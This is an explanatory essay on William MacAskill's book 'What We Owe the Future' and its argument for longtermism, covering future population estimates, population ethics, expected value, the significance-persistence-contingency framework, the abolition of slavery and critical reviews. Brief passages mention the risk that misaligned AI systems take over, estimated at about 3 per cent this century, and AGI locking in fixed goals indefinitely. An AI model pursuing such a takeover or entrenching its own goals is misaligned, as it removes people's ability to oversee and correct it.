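# William MacAskill's "What We Owe the Future" (2022): its argument for longtermism

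## What the book is and how it is organised

*What We Owe the Future* is a work of moral philosophy for general readers by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. Basic Books published the 352-page US edition on 16 August 2022, and Oneworld published the British edition with the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. By "long-term" he means thousands or millions of years, possibly billions.

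The argument has three premises: future people count morally, there could be vast numbers of them, and people alive now can make their lives better. MacAskill concludes that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of the present.

### The author and his change of mind

MacAskill came to longtermism from work on global poverty. He helped to found effective altruism, a movement and research field whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good for others. In 2009 he and the philosopher Toby Ord set up Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a New York Times essay, he recalls the hundreds of millions of dollars raised for bed nets and deworming medicine, and admits that, by comparison, the idea of helping unknown future people at first "left me cold".

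At their first meeting, Ord had told MacAskill he worried that global health might be the wrong focus and that they should work instead on existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill thought this "totally crackpot", he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he also co-founded, in an August 2022 interview. Within three to six months he no longer thought so. But he discussed such risks only briefly in his first book, *Doing Good Better* (2015), and did not turn to them in earnest until 2017.

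Several of his early doubts became chapters of the later book. He had thought existential risk meant only extinction, and caring about extinction for the sake of the far future would have required him to believe that a life never lived is a loss and that future lives will be good. He also suspected that economic growth might do as much for the long term as preventing extinction. He later decided that growth will level off within thousands of years, so speeding it up mainly makes the plateau arrive sooner. In 2009 he could not have named a concrete project, but by 2022 he could point to screening wastewater for new pathogens and to far-ultraviolet lamps that might sterilise the air in a room.

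In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill says he "dropped everything" when the Covid-19 pandemic began and spent two years on research and writing. In the book, he says he wanted to set out the argument "that would have convinced me a decade ago". The wellbeing researcher Michael Plant quotes that line in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), but thinks MacAskill clearly wrote for the general public, not academic philosophers.

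### Longtermism and strong longtermism

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, with a more demanding definition than the one he uses in the book. The more demanding view, now called strong longtermism, holds that positively influencing the long-term future is the most important moral priority, not just one of several. MacAskill has argued for it in a paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, but he does not defend it in the book, as the Stockholm philosopher Krister Bykvist points out in a review also titled *What We Owe The Future*.

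MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for stopping at the weaker claim. First, he guesses that society spends about 0.1 per cent of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and he would be very happy to see 1 per cent, so nobody needs to decide yet whether the right share is 1 per cent or 10. Second, he is much more confident in the weaker claim.

The choice shields MacAskill from some objections. In the book's endnotes, for instance, he replies that a criticism by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applies only if the duty to future people overrides every other reason for action. The choice also leaves his conclusion rather imprecise. As Bykvist notes, MacAskill concedes that he cannot say how much people should care about future generations, only that they should care much more than they do now.

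### The long view: chapters 1 and 2

*What We Owe the Future* has ten chapters in five parts. The printed contents page, reproduced on the Czech library site Obalkyknih.cz, also lists four appendices, which cover further resources, terminology, the framework of chapter 2 and objections to longtermism.

Part I, "The Long View", begins with chapter 1, "The Case for Longtermism", where MacAskill states the three premises and argues for the first two. He turns to the third in chapter 2, "You Can Shape the Course of History". He gives the example of early humans, who probably hunted many giant animals to extinction, including the armoured glyptodonts, and so changed the far future without thinking about it. He then introduces a framework for judging how much long-term value an event adds, based on significance, persistence and contingency.

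Nobody knows what any action will do over such spans, so he needs a way to compare uncertain prospects. He uses expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

In MacAskill's example, a 10 per cent chance of living another 100 years adds 10 years to a person's life expectancy. The probabilities here are credences, a person's own estimates of how likely something is, and MacAskill wants them stated in numbers because words mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The general reportedly responsible for the phrase had meant a 30 per cent chance.

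By this reasoning, an unlikely outcome can decide the matter if the stakes are high enough. As a teenager in Glasgow, MacAskill climbed buildings for fun and once put a foot through a skylight. He now thinks the climbing was foolish because the risk of death, though small, was still too high.

Bykvist does not object much to expected value itself, but he finds it very controversial when the value of an outcome is the summed wellbeing of all future generations, since a tiny chance of an enormously happy or populous future could then justify huge sacrifices today. MacAskill resists that result by holding, in line with common-sense morality, that people may favour their family and friends and must not violate rights for the greater good. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, he calls expected value theory correct, at least setting aside the problem of tiny probabilities. But he sometimes recommends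 an action that scores lower on a naive calculation if it looks good across many worldviews, because people's ability to calculate is limited.

The other distinction that organises the book is between the quality and the length of civilisation's future. A trajectory change is a long-lasting change in how good civilisation is on average while it exists. The philosopher Nick Beckstead coined the term in 2013 for any very long-lasting change in the value of the world, and MacAskill narrowed it with Beckstead's permission. Civilisational safeguarding is MacAskill's own term for extending civilisation's life span, for example by reducing the risk of extinction.

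MacAskill sees more to gain from improving a surviving civilisation's future than from ensuring its survival. He puts the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1 per cent of the best future that people could feasibly achieve. If that best future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, rescuing civilisation from certain extinction gains less than one point, while moving a surviving civilisation from its expected course to the best one gains more than 99. He therefore credits trajectory changes with over a hundred times the potential upside of ensuring survival, though he adds that it is often less clear how to make progress on them. The figure depends entirely on how good he expects the future to be, and he says one could very reasonably hold very different views.

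### Changing the trajectory: chapters 3 and 4

Part II is called "Trajectory Changes". In chapter 3, "Moral Change", MacAskill argues that the values guiding a society can last a long time and could easily have been different. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without the early campaigners.

Chapter 4 is called "Value Lock-In", MacAskill's term for an event after which one value system, or a fixed set of them, persists for an extremely long time. He suspects that history as a whole is malleable early on and rigid later, like molten glass that cools and sets. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, as people can) might cause lock-in, because such systems could copy themselves and pursue the same goals indefinitely. MacAskill thinks lock-in is more than 80 per cent likely to happen at some point, provided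 civilisation lasts long enough, and more than 10 per cent likely to happen this century. If he is right, the present generation may have an influence over future values that later generations will lack.

### Keeping civilisation going: chapters 5 to 7

In Part III, "Safeguarding Civilisation", MacAskill turns from the quality of civilisation's future to its duration. Chapter 5, "Extinction", discusses dangers including engineered pathogens and war between great powers. He puts the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, excluding a takeover by AI systems misaligned with human preferences, which he puts at about 3 per cent.

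Chapter 6, "Collapse", covers catastrophes that destroy industrial society but leave some people alive. MacAskill is fairly optimistic about these. He puts the chance of a catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology at about 1 per cent, and the chance of recovering from it at 95 per cent or more. His estimate for recovery falls below 90 per cent if people have already burned the easily reached fossil fuels, because survivors would need them to industrialise again. By the figures he cites, surface coal still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy as of 2010, slightly more than the world took from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Leaving this coal in the ground would therefore help survivors rebuild, as well as benefit the climate.

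Even if civilisation recovered from a collapse, the collapse would be evidence that advanced civilisations are fragile. In a simple example in the notes, MacAskill imagines a person who gives 90 per cent credence to a model on which a civilisation at today's level of technology has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing within a century, and 10 per cent credence to a model on which the chance is 40 per cent. The overall chance is about 5 per cent. If a collapse then happens, the person should use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, to raise their credence in the second model from 10 to about 82 per cent. The chance of another collapse after recovery is then about 33 per cent. MacAskill says that more realistic starting credences would produce a smaller jump.

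Chapter 7, "Stagnation", treats stalled technological progress as a danger alongside extinction and collapse. MacAskill worries that a society whose technology stops advancing could spend centuries able to build terrible weapons but not the defences against them. Progress is also getting harder to achieve. On his deliberately cautious estimate, each doubling of the technological level takes a fourfold increase in research effort. The forecast he trusts most has world population peaking soon after the middle of the century, which would shrink the supply of researchers. Of four paths for this century, he thinks a slowdown tending towards stagnation is the most likely, at 35 per cent. He gives faster growth 30 per cent, growth at the present rate 25 per cent, and a catastrophe that kills billions 10 per cent.

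### Would the end of the world be bad? Chapters 8 and 9

Safeguarding is worth the effort only if a longer future is better than a shorter one. MacAskill defends that assumption in Part IV, "Assessing the End of the World". In chapter 8, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", he rejects the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating a person with a happy life is in itself neither good nor bad. His position is close to the total view, according to which one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total.

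MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he regards the question as "essentially irrelevant" to longtermism as such, which makes the chapter's late position in the book easier to understand. A reader who sees no loss in people never being born can still care whether those who will exist live under a perpetual dictatorship. But such a reader loses much of the reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future.

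Chapter 9, "Will the Future Be Good or Bad?", addresses whether civilisation is worth extending, since extending it would only add to the misery if most future lives were miserable. MacAskill tentatively concludes that the expected value of the future is positive, partly because people set out to bring about good things far more often than they pursue bad things for their own sake.

### What to do: chapter 10

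Part V, "Taking Action", has a single chapter, "What to Do". MacAskill begins by noting that a person in 1500 who wanted to improve today's world would have had little idea how. He likens our position to an expedition into uncharted terrain and draws three rules from the comparison.

- Take robustly good actions. Matches, a sharp knife and first aid supplies help almost anywhere.
- Build up options. Travellers unsure of their destination should keep as many routes open as they can, and stay out of ravines they cannot climb out of.
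- Learn more. The party can climb a hill for a better view, or send scouts ahead.

Which rule matters most depends on the problem. MacAskill recommends direct work on problems where good outcomes are easy to recognise, such as climate change and pandemic preparedness. For less settled matters, such as the safety of artificial general intelligence and longtermism itself, he would first build up a research field. He chooses among problems by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is.

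For individuals, he puts the choice of career first. Working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years adds up to 80,000 hours. People readily spend six minutes choosing where to go for a two-hour dinner, or 5 per cent of the dinner's length. The same share of a career is 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time research. His advice, as he summarised it for Publishers Weekly, follows the expedition rules fairly closely. He suggests that readers try out promising paths on a small scale, then take a chance on one that could go very well while keeping a fallback, and later use the skills and standing they gain on the most pressing problems. He gives personal fit a lot of weight. He also recommends donating, which he thinks does far more than changing one's own consumption.

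Much of this would be sound advice for someone who had never heard of longtermism, so Plant skips the material on charities and careers. Bykvist objects that MacAskill writes here mostly about individuals and the movement they might join, although preventing climate change or an AI takeover surely requires reform of legal, political and economic institutions. Bykvist would have liked to know what MacAskill thinks of, for example, an ombudsman who speaks for future generations when governments make major decisions.

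### The material online, and the reception

MacAskill put much of the supporting work on the book's website, including the full set of endnotes with its own bibliography. The hardback and the e-book include only some of the endnotes. In a long note to chapter 2, he lists most of the credences given above and warns that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

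The site also hosts twelve research reports, listed in What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials*. Some give background, such as one on how violent life was before farming. In others, researchers check evidence that the book's argument depends on. One team replicated and extended seven econometric papers on whether events and values affect people's descendants several generations later, and found moderate evidence that they do. In another report, forecasters with strong track records analysed 22 questions about the long-term risks of climate change. Other reports cover the likely number of future lives, artificial general intelligence and lock-in, and the neuron counts of vertebrates, which are relevant to how much weight to give animals when judging whether the world is good on balance.

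The book went straight onto the New York Times bestseller list. Kelsey Piper's review in the magazine Asterisk, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, contrasts the wave of reviews, podcasts and advertisements that accompanied it with the modest launch of *Doing Good Better*. Bykvist judged that MacAskill had made a good case for longtermism, despite gaps in the philosophy. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* is a hostile review. It traces even his moderate version of longtermism to the utilitarian idea that value is something to maximise, and says his claims "miss the mark" more often than not.

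## Do future people count, and how many could there be?

MacAskill calls his three premises simple and not particularly controversial. For the premise that future people count, he relies on everyday examples more than on theory. In one, a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail, and it shatters. If nobody clears up the shards, a child will later cut herself badly on them. He thinks it does not matter whether the accident will happen in a week, a decade or a century, since "harm is harm, whenever it occurs". According to the book's notes, he adapted the example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

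He then argues that people matter even if they live thousands of years from now, just as they matter even if they live thousands of miles away. He also imagines that we discover Atlantis, a vast civilisation at the bottom of the sea, and realise that the waste we dump in the ocean is poisoning its citizens. We have no special ties to the Atlanteans and owe them no favours, but he thinks we should still take seriously how our actions affect them.

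MacAskill grants two reasons for caring more about the living. People may favour their family, friends and fellow citizens, nearly all of whom are alive now. People also owe something to those who have benefited them, and future generations cannot benefit us as teachers, engineers and taxpayers do. He partly offsets the second reason in a note. We have gained enormously from past generations, who bred our crops and built up our medicine, so perhaps we should benefit future generations in turn. He therefore claims only that future people matter significantly, not that their interests must always get the same weight as those of people alive today.

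### How many people there could be

For the premise about numbers, MacAskill starts with a cautious case in which humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, and the population stays at eight billion. With one full population per century, a million years holds 10,000 populations:

8 billion × 10,000 = 80 trillion people

If humanity lasts a million years, its population stays at about 8 billion, and people live 100 years, then future people number about 80 trillion and outnumber the living by ten thousand to one. This estimate is rough, because our species has already existed for about 300,000 of those years and people live 73 years on average. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, so correcting both gives a similar figure of about 77 trillion.

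Humanity could also last much longer. MacAskill assumes that Earth will stay habitable for another 500 million years, which is below the estimates of 800 million to 1.3 billion in his notes. A 10 per cent chance of surviving that long gives humanity a life expectancy of at least 50 million years. This average is compatible with a 90 per cent chance that civilisation ends within a few centuries. Population could likewise grow far more than it could shrink. It can fall by eight billion at most, but it would rise to seventy billion if all the world's land outside Antarctica were as crowded as the Netherlands.

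Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a research report on the book's website, gives more detailed estimates. He expects at least 100 trillion future lives if humanity never leaves Earth, based on 11 billion lives per century (the United Nations' population projection for 2100) over a million years. He bases the million years on evidence about natural hazards, such as the fossil record of other mammals. He also cites estimates of the chance of human extinction within a century, mostly between 1 and 20 per cent. He does not shorten the million years to account for this risk, because a species that learned to protect itself could last hundreds of millions of years, which more than makes up for the chance of an early end.

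That reasoning requires the risk of extinction to fall eventually. If it stayed at 1 per cent per century forever, humanity could expect to last only about 100 centuries, and the expected number of future lives would be about 1.1 trillion.

Newberry's estimate of the true total is far larger, at about 10³⁰ lives, and he regards it as more speculative. It assumes that humanity may settle space and that many of its descendants may be digital persons, minds that run on computers and matter morally as people do. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. If 1 per cent of the Sun's output ran digital minds at 20 watts each, roughly what a human brain uses, the Solar System could hold about 10²³ of them at a time. At one life per century, that gives 10³⁰ lives over ten million centuries. Newberry's table gives about 10³⁶ biological lives if humanity settles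 the whole galaxy, so a one-in-a-million chance of that would by itself contribute 10³⁰ lives to the expected total.

Newberry also calculates a total for an extremely sceptical reader, who gives settling the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out settlement beyond it, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons. He reports 10²⁸ lives, but multiplying the listed inputs gives only about 10²³, which is still a billion times the Earth-bound figure.

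Newberry also considers the Doomsday Argument, a statistical case against such a large future. The argument is that a vast future would place us in the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, and we should be surprised to find ourselves there. He replies that the argument is highly contested. Under one rival assumption, a person should reason as if drawn at random from all possible people, which makes a large population more likely and exactly cancels the effect.

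Numbers this large weaken the concession about partiality. Even if each future person counted for only a hundredth as much as a living one, the 80 trillion would outweigh the living by a hundred to one. On these figures, a modest discount cannot justify giving priority to the present. That would take a different argument, such as that there is a limit to how much morality can demand, or that most of these people do not count at all.

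### From three premises to a key priority

Plant objects that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and offers a parody. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it hardly follows that helping philosophers is a key moral priority of our time. The same reasoning would apply to almost any group, making nearly everything a key priority. Plant adds that MacAskill neither defines "key moral priority" nor compares longtermism with rivals such as global poverty.

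The argument needs a comparative premise, for example that a given amount of effort can do far more good for future people than it can in most other uses. It also needs a principle that anything with so large an advantage is a key priority. The parody then fails, because nobody thinks that helping philosophers does more good than most alternatives. MacAskill supplies part of what is missing when he says that, other things being equal, one should save ten people from a fire rather than one. But a large population does not by itself make helping it effective, so the repaired argument also needs a strong version of the third premise, on which present efforts greatly improve the far future in expectation.

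### People who might never exist

Plant's other main objection is to the comparison between time and space. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they live depends on our actions. If humanity goes extinct, there will be none. Plant asks how we can benefit or harm someone who does not exist, when we cannot harm James Bond. He thinks MacAskill should have used the premise "hypothetical people count", which readers might have doubted.

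The bottle example does not settle this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes a variation in which the hiker returns ten years later, sees the child cut herself, and is relieved to learn that she is eight, since she did not exist when he dropped the bottle. His relief is absurd, but the child was going to be born whether or not he cleared up the glass, and Plant readily accepts that we should count people who will exist anyway. The Atlanteans also exist whatever we do.

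Large-scale decisions are different because they change who is born. Each person came from one sperm out of about two hundred million, and a slight change in timing would have produced someone else. A policy that alters when people meet, travel or go to bed will therefore eventually lead to an entirely different population. Plant imagines a policy that leads to Bob being born instead of Angela. Even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, the policy has not made him better off, because he would not have existed without it. More generally, acts that shape the future also change who will exist, so they make no particular person better off. This is called the non-identity problem. Plant says it makes the third premise, taken literally, false, because we cannot improve the lives of far-future people and can only replace some possible people with others.

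MacAskill responds by judging outcomes as a whole. On this view, a future with Bob is better than one with Angela, although it is not better for either of them. One can accept this and still hold the intuition of neutrality, that adding Bob is no better than adding nobody. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this intuition its slogan in 1973: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

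### The argument against neutrality

In a 2023 review of the book for the journal *philinq*, B.V.E. Hyde finds none of MacAskill's arguments against neutrality sound. Most people think it wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable, and MacAskill argues that whatever makes misery count against creating a person should make happiness count in favour. He also says that the world seems better to him for having his happy nephews and nieces in it, and cites a 2022 psychology study in which people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Hyde replies that people's intuitions do not establish what they should think, and that at least two of the other arguments assume their conclusions.

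MacAskill also appeals to the fragility of identity. A good policy produces a future with different, somewhat happier people from those who would otherwise have existed, and most of us would call that an improvement. This supports the claim that adding a happier person to the world is better than adding a less happy one, but it does not show that adding either is better than adding no one.

The most sophisticated argument, which MacAskill takes from John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004), is meant to close that gap. A couple are deciding whether to have a child. The mother has a vitamin deficiency, and if she conceives now, the child will suffer from migraines but still have a good life. If she waits until the deficiency has passed, she will have a different child, without migraines. Suppose that neutrality means that having a child and having none are equally good:

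1. Having no child is exactly as good as having the child with migraines.
2. Having no child is exactly as good as having the healthy child.
3. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthy child.

But the healthy child is clearly the better choice, so one of the first two statements must be false. MacAskill concludes that creating a person with a good life is not neutral. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale singles out this argument in *practical reasoning* (2022) as characteristically bad.

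In *The New Moral Mathematics*, his August 2022 review for the Boston Review, the philosopher Kieran Setiya replies that neutrality means having a child with a good life is "on a par" with staying childless, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal either. He compares this with choosing between life as a philosopher and life as a poet. Even if neither is better, it does not follow that a philosopher's life is equally good whatever the pay. Similarly, having either child can be on a par with having none, and having the healthy child can still be better than having the child with migraines. The contradiction arises only if any two outcomes must be either equal or ranked, an assumption Hyde finds in Broome's book.

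This seems to me a sufficient answer to the argument as stated.

Neutrality still has problems of its own, which the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell sets out in *Puzzles for Everyone*, a response to Setiya. If adding happy people never makes the world better, then a future utopia is no better than a barren, lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people alive today could outweigh the loss of every future generation. Chappell points out that nobody is neutral about adding good years to their own life, and he doubts that neutrality about adding good lives is much easier to defend.

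Other philosophers restrict neutrality about adding people. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts that Broome's argument defeats the unrestricted version. She is neutral only where no other outcome would be better for those same people. This restriction handles a case in which a pregnant woman could cure her deficiency and spare the child she is already carrying, but as it stands it does not handle the couple in the book, who are choosing between two different children.

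### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, which MacAskill comes close to accepting, the future with Bob is better because it contains more total wellbeing. This is a simple answer to the non-identity problem, but the view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any world of extremely happy people, a world where everyone's life is barely worth living would be better if it had enough people.

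Alexander shows how to get there by small steps. He scores lives from 100, the happiest possible, down through 0, where a person does not care whether they live or die.

| World | People | Wellbeing of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 billion |
| B | 5 billion, plus 5 billion more | 100 and 80 | 900 billion |
| C | 10 billion | 95 | 950 billion |

World B has the same happy people as World A, plus others who also live well and don't make them worse off. World C is more equal than World B and has higher average wellbeing. Each change looks like an improvement, and repeating the two steps leads towards an enormous population with lives barely above zero. Alexander ends with a trillion people at 0.01, but their total wellbeing is only 10 billion. On the total view, it would take more than 50 trillion such people for the outcome to be better than World A.

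MacAskill accepts that the conclusion is unintuitive. He and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement saying that the fact that a theory leads to it should not be a decisive reason to reject the theory. Plant worries that readers will take this for a grudging consensus, when many philosophers still consider the total view unacceptable. Alexander refuses the first step and stays in World A, though he cannot offer a set of principles that avoids every bad result.

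Because MacAskill is uncertain which theory is right, he ends up with a critical level view, on which a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold *c*:

value of adding a life = wellbeing − *c*

He sets the threshold low but above zero. If *c* is 1, a life at 0.01 makes the world worse by 0.99, so no number of such lives could be better than World A. Enough lives at 1.01 still could, so the repugnant conclusion returns at a slightly higher standard of living. The view also has the ugly implication that adding one person in torment at −100 is better than adding a thousand people at 0.5, because the first lowers the value of the world by 101 and the second by 500. As Plant notes, a low threshold makes little practical difference, but a higher one weakens the case for longtermism.

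### What survives if neutrality is true

The case for preventing extinction is weakened most if future people would add no value by existing. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future generations. But on the view that those generations would add no value, the second war is worse mainly because it also kills the people the first would have spared.

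By Setiya's figures, even if humanity's future holds only 8 trillion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8 million lives in expectation, which on a simple count is better than saving a million people today. If neutrality is right, nearly all of those 8 million lives no longer count. MacAskill's case for making future civilisation big and his suggestion that having children is a way of doing good would fail too.

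Some reasons to prevent extinction remain. An extinction this century would kill everyone alive at the time, and Alexander thinks that is reason enough to work on pandemics and AI. A commenter on Chappell's essay adds that people often build institutions or contribute to science because they expect civilisation to continue, and that much of this work would lose its meaning if it did not. But these reasons concern the interests of people who exist, so they are no stronger if trillions more might follow.

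The case for improving future lives is much stronger, but different people would live under freedom than under a perpetual dictatorship, so even someone who prefers freedom must accept that a happier population is better than a less happy one when no particular person gains. Setiya's reply about the two children is compatible with that view. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone would have to give up most of this case as well.

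### Will the future be good?

MacAskill begins his case for optimism in chapter 9 with a survey he commissioned from psychologists. From the results, he concludes that about 10 per cent of people today have lives below neutral wellbeing, while most have lives that are good on balance. He also argues that people are likely to become happier as the world grows richer. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that countries do not get happier as their incomes rise, but Hyde notes that later work with better data suggests they do.

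The historical trends in chapter 1 also support him. Two hundred years ago, life expectancy was below 30 and more than 80 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty, compared with 73 years and less than 10 per cent now. But trends can reverse. Slavery had almost disappeared from England and France by the end of the twelfth century, and both countries later traded slaves on a massive scale. The survey also covers only people, and MacAskill counts the growing number of animals in factory farms among the trends going the wrong way.

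None of this evidence is much help in predicting a future of millions of years, so MacAskill's argument relies heavily on his point that people seldom pursue bad things for their own sake. That point is a reason to think a future designed to be wonderful is more likely than one designed to be terrible, but it is less reassuring about harm people cause while pursuing something else. Factory farmers, for example, do not aim to make animals suffer, but very large numbers of animals suffer as a result of their farming.

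## Can we predictably change the far future?

Even if the future will be vast and good, people today have a reason to act for its sake only if they can affect it. MacAskill's third premise is that they can. Present actions certainly have some distant effects, since even a short delay changes who is born. It is much harder to find an action whose good effects are foreseeable and lasting and would not have happened anyway.

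### Significance, persistence and contingency

In chapter 2, MacAskill splits the long-term value of an event into three factors. Significance is the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts once someone brings it about, and contingency is the share of that time during which it would not have existed without the event.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) expresses this in formulas. T is the total time the state of affairs holds if the event happens, and V is the total value it contributes in that time. ΔT and ΔV are the differences the event makes to T and V.

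significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

When the three are multiplied, T and ΔT cancel and leave ΔV, the value that the event adds. In the example MacAskill and his co-authors give, a feature of the world becomes more valuable over four periods:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event? | no | yes | yes | no |
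| Present with the event? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The event adds periods 1 and 4, which are worth 9 together, so significance is 9/2 per period. Persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2:

9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9

Adding 1 and 8 is an easier way to get the same answer. The formula is useful when nobody can list the periods but people can still roughly estimate each factor. Rough estimates may be enough when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude. Persistence times contingency equals ΔT, the added duration, which is two periods in this example. A change that lasts a million years therefore scores zero if the same state of affairs would have existed for all of those years anyway.

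Under uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues replace V and T with their expected values. They warn against averaging each factor separately and then multiplying, because the result can differ from the expected value of the product. Suppose a reform is equally likely to last a million years but have come at the same time anyway, or to last ten years and depend entirely on the reformers. In expectation, the reformers add five years. But the reform's average persistence is about 500,000 years and its average contingency is 0.5, which multiply to about 250,000 years. MacAskill says in a note that this difference won't matter hugely for his purposes. It could matter a good deal if the most durable reforms tend to be those somebody would have made eventually.

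The large Ice Age animals illustrate all three factors. The significance of their extinction is how much better or worse the world is, per year, without glyptodonts and giant sloths. Its persistence is enormous, since the animals will be absent until the end of the universe unless someone recreates them. (MacAskill assumes that the universe has an end date, so that nothing persists for an infinite time.)

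How contingent the extinction of the glyptodonts was depends on whether they would have died out anyway. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, most had already survived a dozen or more swings between glacial and warmer periods, and they vanished only around or after the time people arrived. Researchers who blame the climate reply that there are few known kill sites and that the first hunters were probably too few to have caused the extinction. If hunting was the cause, the extinction was highly contingent on the arrival of humans. But if a single band had spared its local glyptodonts, the next band would probably have killed them, so the extinction depended little on any one band's choice. A reader deciding what to do today is in a position more like that of a single band than that of all the arriving humans together.

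### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

The hunters did not intend their effect on the far future, but early campaigners against slavery, such as the eighteenth-century Quaker Benjamin Lay, wanted abolition, which MacAskill thinks might not have happened without them.

The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the slave trade because its economic interests had shifted. MacAskill sides with later historians who reject this because slavery was still profitable. In 1805–06, just before Parliament banned the trade, British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Ending slavery in the 1830s cost taxpayers £20 million in compensation to the planters, and Britons paid 48 per cent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four of slavery. Britain also spent heavily to stop other countries' slave trade. In 1814 about 750,000 people signed petitions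 for an international ban, and the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, used threats and bribes to get an agreement. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign against the trade cost about 2 per cent of national income a year.

This shows that economics did not force abolition when it came, but it does not show that abolition would never have come otherwise. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown calls the British campaign "fortuitous" and imagines a world in which Britain narrowly avoids war with its American colonies and then hesitates to provoke a united bloc of slaveholders. Michael Taylor, another historian MacAskill consulted, thinks the 1833 act needed a Tory collapse, a reformed Parliament and slave revolts to coincide, but that without this it would have been delayed only by decades.

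Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened without the early abolitionists. In the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights, many people had the same ideas at around the same time. He supposes, generously, that the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years. That would be a magnificent achievement, he says, but "disappointingly short-term" as evidence that people can shape the next million years. He also says that no historical example in the book convincingly meets all three of MacAskill's criteria.

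The comparison with other movements is weaker than it looks, because abolition in one country often led to abolition in another. One historian describes the London abolition society as the "parent" of its French counterpart, and British committees later pressed Saudi Arabia, which kept slavery until 1962. Progress was also uneven. A Chinese ruler abolished slavery in AD 17, yet seventeenth-century registers from the early Qing state listed more than two million slaves. Nazi Germany used around eleven million forced labourers. MacAskill imagines rerunning history a hundred times, each time until technology reaches today's level. He thinks it more likely than not that at least 1 per cent of humanity would be enslaved in between ten and ninety of the reruns. Even if he is right, slavery could still end a few centuries later in all of them.

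Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that abolition, once achieved, lasts a million years and is equally valuable in each of them. If the campaigners only brought it forward by 300 years:

contingency = 300 / 1,000,000 = 0.0003

Now suppose that there was also a 10 per cent chance that without them abolition would never have come. The expected added duration is then 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,270 years:

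contingency = 100,270 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.1

The campaign is now worth over 300 times as much, almost entirely because of the 10 per cent chance. Even a chance of 3 in 10,000 would add as much value as the 300 years. So the dispute between Plant and MacAskill depends on how likely slavery was to be permanent.

Strong vested interests are not enough to make slavery permanent. If abolitionists had only a 1 per cent chance of success each century, they would succeed after 10,000 years on average, and the chance of their failing for a million years (10,000 centuries) would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. For slavery to last that long, something would have to reduce the chance of abolition per century almost to zero.

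### How values could harden

MacAskill compares history to cooling glass, and he calls the present, while the glass is still soft, a period of plasticity. The US Constitution hardened in this way on a small scale. The states had ratified ten amendments by 1791, but they have ratified only one since 1971, and James Madison had proposed that one in 1789. The states ratified it in 1992 after a campaign by Gregory Watson, who had argued in a student paper that it was still open for ratification.

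Some value systems have lasted much longer. In ancient China, Confucians competed with several other schools of thought, and the Qin dynasty burned books and executed scholars. Confucianism gained official favour under the next dynasty, the Han, and eventually became the philosophy of public life and government. Its influence has lasted about two thousand years, which is still only 0.2% of a million years.

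For effects that last longer, MacAskill relies on artificial general intelligence. In *AGI and Lock-In*, a report on the book's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years.

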